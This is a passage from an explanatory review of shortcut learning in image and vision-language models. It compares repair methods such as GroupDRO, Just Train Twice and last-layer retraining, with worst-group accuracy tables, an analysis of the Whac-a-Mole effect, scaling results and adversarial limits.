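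The method still needs someone who knows about the backgrounds, because the developer has to decide how long to train the first model and how often to repeat the examples. When Liu and colleagues made these choices by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5%. When they used only 119 labelled pictures to make the choices, it was 86.9%, and with half as many it was 76.0%.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes an even simpler repair, which is to train a network in the ordinary way and then retrain only the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. This should work if the earlier layers already represent the bird and the last layer merely gives the background too much weight. Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that most of the forgetting happens in the last layer is consistent with this.

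In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) reran all three methods with the same type of network. The table compares the resulting worst-group accuracies with those that Liu and colleagues reported in 2021, before last-layer retraining existed.

| Method | Waterbirds, 2021 | Waterbirds, 2026 | CelebA, 2021 | CelebA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 74.1% | 47.2% | 44.8% |
| GroupDRO | 91.4% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 87.6% |
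| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 80.6% | 81.1% | 49.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | – | 92.2% | – | 89.9% |

Last-layer retraining did best on both collections, even though it is the quickest of the three methods. Just Train Twice hardly helped on CelebA. This may be partly because Alavi always used the network from the end of training, and the method is sensitive to such choices.

### When counterexamples are scarce

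These repairs worked with dozens of images of waterbirds on land, but a hospital may have fewer counterexamples. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested repairs under such conditions. In four of their nine tests, the shortcut agreed with the right answer in 98% of the 800 training images. Each of the two answers therefore had only eight counterexamples for training, plus two for choosing the settings. In four variants of these tests, counterexamples were this scarce for only one of the answers. One dataset was real and unaltered, and consisted of microscope images of ovarian follicles. The task was to recognise the follicle's stage of growth, and the shortcut was its size. The smallest group in this dataset had 93 training images.

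The table shows the worst-group accuracy of the original networks, and of the same networks after each of three repairs, for the first four tests and the follicles. The last column shows the results for counterfactual knowledge distillation, which creates the missing counterexamples. A program changes each image just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher checks whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image goes into the training data with its old label.

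| Task (shortcut) | Original | Last layer | GroupDRO | Created counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colouring) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Follicle growth (size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

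Last-layer retraining reached its highest score on the follicles, where it had the most counterexamples, and it outperformed the other two repairs there. On the other tasks, the networks had usually memorised the few counterexamples already, so the loss was close to zero and retraining had little to correct. Delzer and Bender point out that examples kept out of the original training would probably have worked better. They also did not pretrain their networks on other images. In one of Alavi's experiments, a network trained from scratch never learned to represent the core feature properly, and in that case retraining the last layer cannot recover it.

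Creating counterexamples looks like the best method overall, but the comparison favours it. The teacher was a second network, used in place of a human expert, who would have had to judge thousands of altered images. Delzer and Bender had trained this network on balanced data, so the method had indirect access to many more counterexamples than the other methods had. The method also lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2% in a variant of the cancer task.

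So the premise that shortcuts persist is mostly false for a known shortcut if the developer can collect enough counterexamples. It is more plausible when counterexamples are scarce, but even then some repair usually helped.

### What training data cannot settle

A program might be able to find a shortcut that nobody knows about. Delzer and Bender tried one that makes a heatmap of the parts of each image that influenced the network's answer, then groups similar heatmaps. It worked well for the squares but produced no usable groups for gender, tending instead to sort the portraits by background colour. It also sorted some of the tissue images by a black bar that appeared only on images of healthy tissue. The researchers had not planned either as a shortcut, so the program may have found two more.

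But even a perfect program couldn't tell from the training data alone which features are shortcuts. Suppose features A and B each match the right answer 90% of the time, and for a given answer their mistakes are independent. A thousand examples would divide roughly like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 810 | 90 |
| A wrong | 90 | 10 |

Two different worlds could produce these data. In one, A is the core feature and B will match the answer only 10% of the time in use. In the other, the roles are reversed. Exchanging A and B leaves the table unchanged, so a learning program given only the data must behave the same way in both worlds. If it follows A, it will be right 90% of the time in one world and 10% in the other. That averages 50%, and no other rule does better. More examples don't help, because both worlds produce the same ones.

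People can often solve the problem because they know which part of the picture is the bird. Extra information about the examples can also help. Suppose half the examples come from each of two years. A was right 90% of the time in both years, while B was right 95% of the time in the first year and 85% in the second. The combined table is the same, but anyone who knows which year each example came from can see that B is less stable.

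*ZIN* (2022) studies when such information is enough. It proves, under certain assumptions, that its method will keep a shortcut that looks stable in every division of the data that the extra information allows. For example, if B had been right 90% of the time in both years, knowing the year would not have helped. Likewise, if all the hospitals use portable X-ray machines in the same way, knowing which hospital each X-ray came from would not reveal that a COVID-19 detector relies on recognising those machines.

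Just Train Twice seems to get around this limit by assuming that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature. It trains a second model with extra copies of the examples that an early model got wrong. If the core feature is easier to learn, those may mainly be examples in which the core feature is unclear or the label is wrong, and repeating them could do harm.

### The Whac-a-Mole effect

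A model may also have several shortcuts, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that removing one can lead the model to rely on others. Tests for the removed shortcut would not reveal this. In 2023, Zhiheng Li and other researchers called this shift the Whac-a-Mole effect, after the arcade game in which a new mole pops up when the player hits one. They demonstrated it with UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which both the background and a nearby object usually match the type of car. In Alavi's tests, Just Train Twice made networks less dependent on the background, but a misleading object then lowered their accuracy by 16.4 points, more than it had before.

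Alavi gives a mathematical explanation for a simple linear model. The developer trains on edited pictures, for example with the backgrounds replaced at random, so that the model can no longer use the edited feature. Each feature has a strength, which in one version of the theory is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). For pictures in which the core feature is intact, the model's margin is

core feature + unedited shortcuts that agree with the answer − unedited shortcuts that disagree

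The model answers correctly if the margin is positive. Suppose the core feature has a strength of 2, the background 1.5 and a watermark 3, which means that they are right about 88%, 82% and 95% of the time. The margins are then:

| Pictures in which | No edits | Backgrounds edited | Watermarks edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut misleads | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Only the background misleads | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
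| Only the watermark misleads | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Both mislead | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

When trained on unedited pictures, the model gets pictures with a misleading watermark right, because the core feature and the background together outweigh the watermark. After training with edited backgrounds, it gets these pictures wrong because it no longer uses the background, which had happened to help offset the watermark. The weight it gives the watermark has not increased.

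Alavi proves that such losses never affect the worst case in this model. Editing one more shortcut always raises the lowest margin, in the example from −2.5 to −1 or 0.5, so worst-group accuracy over all combinations cannot fall. The developer doesn't have to edit every shortcut, because it is enough for the core feature to be stronger than all the unedited shortcuts combined. In the example, editing only the watermarks achieves this.

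The theory also covers bad edits. A program usually checks whether an edit has left the right answer unchanged, and it sometimes accepts an edit that damaged the bird. If p is how often the core feature is right and q is the probability that corresponds to the combined log-odds of the unedited shortcuts, the model gets every group right only if the share of bad edits stays below

(p − q) / (2p − 1)

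In the example with edited watermarks, the limit is (0.88 − 0.82)/0.76, or about 8%. If the developer edits the backgrounds too, q is 0.5 and the limit rises to 50%. The limit can be much lower when the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcuts. In a simulation of that case, one bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

Tests with deep networks mostly confirmed the theory. Alavi added watermarks to a version of Waterbirds and trained networks on edited pictures. Editing the backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, and editing the watermarks lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with edited backgrounds, 85.8% with edited watermarks and 98.2% with both. The Whac-a-Mole effect was therefore small compared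 with the gain in worst-group accuracy. It was much larger in a test with eight planted shortcuts, where training with edits for four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

However, *MiMu* (2025), which proposes another way to reduce reliance on multiple shortcuts, suggests that a model may rely less on a strong shortcut when a weak one is also present.

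Alavi also built a program that guesses which shortcuts caused a model's mistakes and retrains the model on suitably edited examples. When the program could choose edits from a library that already contained the right kinds, worst-group accuracy was 93.5% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars, better than any of the three older methods. When another program generated the edits, the figures were 80.0% and 72.0%, and the result on CelebA was slightly worse than with ordinary training. The guesses were usually right, but only 14–43% of the accepted background edits changed the type of background. For language models, training on twelve kinds of rewritten sentences raised accuracy on HANS only from 59.0% to 64.7%.

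### Larger models and more data

Developers might not need special repairs if better models relied less on shortcuts. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested this in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, using 194 public models that match pictures with descriptions. They did not train the models further, so any shortcuts came from the pictures and captions used in the original training. The table shows how strongly a model's size and the amount of its training data correlated with its results, on a scale from −1 to 1.

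| | ImageNet (average accuracy) | CelebA (worst group) | UrbanCars (worst group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at recognising objects in general, but hardly any better on UrbanCars, where they had to resist two shortcuts at once, the background and a second object in the image. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both shortcuts matched the car and 0.16 when both were misleading, which suggests that larger models are partly better at using context. The correlation between training data and accuracy was about the same in both cases (0.53 and 0.54).

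Larger models are often trained on more data, so Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only size varied. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars fell by 4.2 points on average, but it rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13. In one series of four models, from smallest to largest, it was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%. These results are better evidence that increasing size doesn't reliably help than that it does harm. They also depended on the wording of the descriptions. With a different set, the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 0.19 instead of 0.05.

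The quality of the training data may matter as much as the quantity. Models trained on one carefully selected collection of about two billion pictures averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to selection, but the two sets of models also differed in design. Models trained on another pair of collections, one filtered and one unfiltered, averaged 62.0% in both cases. In comparisons between models of the same design, selected and larger collections did tend to give better results.

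The 194 models had at most 3.6 billion parameters and match pictures with words without step-by-step reasoning, so the study is weak evidence about the most capable systems. Those systems do well on several older tests. OpenAI's o1-preview did about equally well on the common and rare tasks that had separated GPT-4's scores, and on the everyday scenarios with unstated requirements, the most selective model matched the human raters. But newer tests of a similar kind still expose blind spots. In mid-2026, red herrings lowered the economics scores of 37 of 38 models. Better models seem to lose particular blind spots but still tend to have others.

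Background shortcuts also persist in models that can converse about pictures. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines models, including Qwen3.5-9B, that report objects because they usually appear in similar scenes. One version of its remedy uses pictures of an object without its usual surroundings and pictures of the surroundings without the object. Further training preserves the model's answers to the first set and makes it less likely to report the object in the second. The paper reports fewer invented objects, with overall performance the same or better in most tests. As with Waterbirds, though, a person or program must first work out which surroundings to use.

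### An adversary who adapts

Worst-group accuracy measures how well a model handles known kinds of natural failure. Researchers choose the groups in advance, and the test pictures don't change in response to the repair. An adversary can look for a group that nobody thought of, as the retrained attackers did when they beat the repaired versions of KataGo. Alavi provides a statistical guarantee for repaired models, but it covers only shortcuts for which the developer had an edit, not combinations of them.

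A low error rate is also less reassuring when someone can choose the inputs. A model with a worst-group accuracy of 98.2% still gets 1.8% of that group wrong. If an attacker can try 100 different pictures from the group, and the errors are independent, the chance of finding at least one the model gets wrong is 1 − 0.982¹⁰⁰, or about 84%. An attacker who gets only one attempt, or whom the defender will notice after a few failures, is much less likely to succeed.

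Some attacks also exploit features that these methods cannot detect. If a non-robust feature is reliable on every ordinary picture, GroupDRO and Just Train Twice have no counterexamples to emphasise, and a balanced set for retraining the last layer would contain none either. Developers can create counterexamples by attacking the model during training, but this can lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, as it did with the tissue images.

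A repair for natural failures may still make an adversary's work harder, because it removes the easiest exploit to find. Researchers would have to let an attacker train against the repaired model to measure how much harder the work becomes. Sagawa and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Alavi all measured worst-group accuracy on fixed sets of pictures, so their results do not show how long a repaired model would withstand such an attacker.
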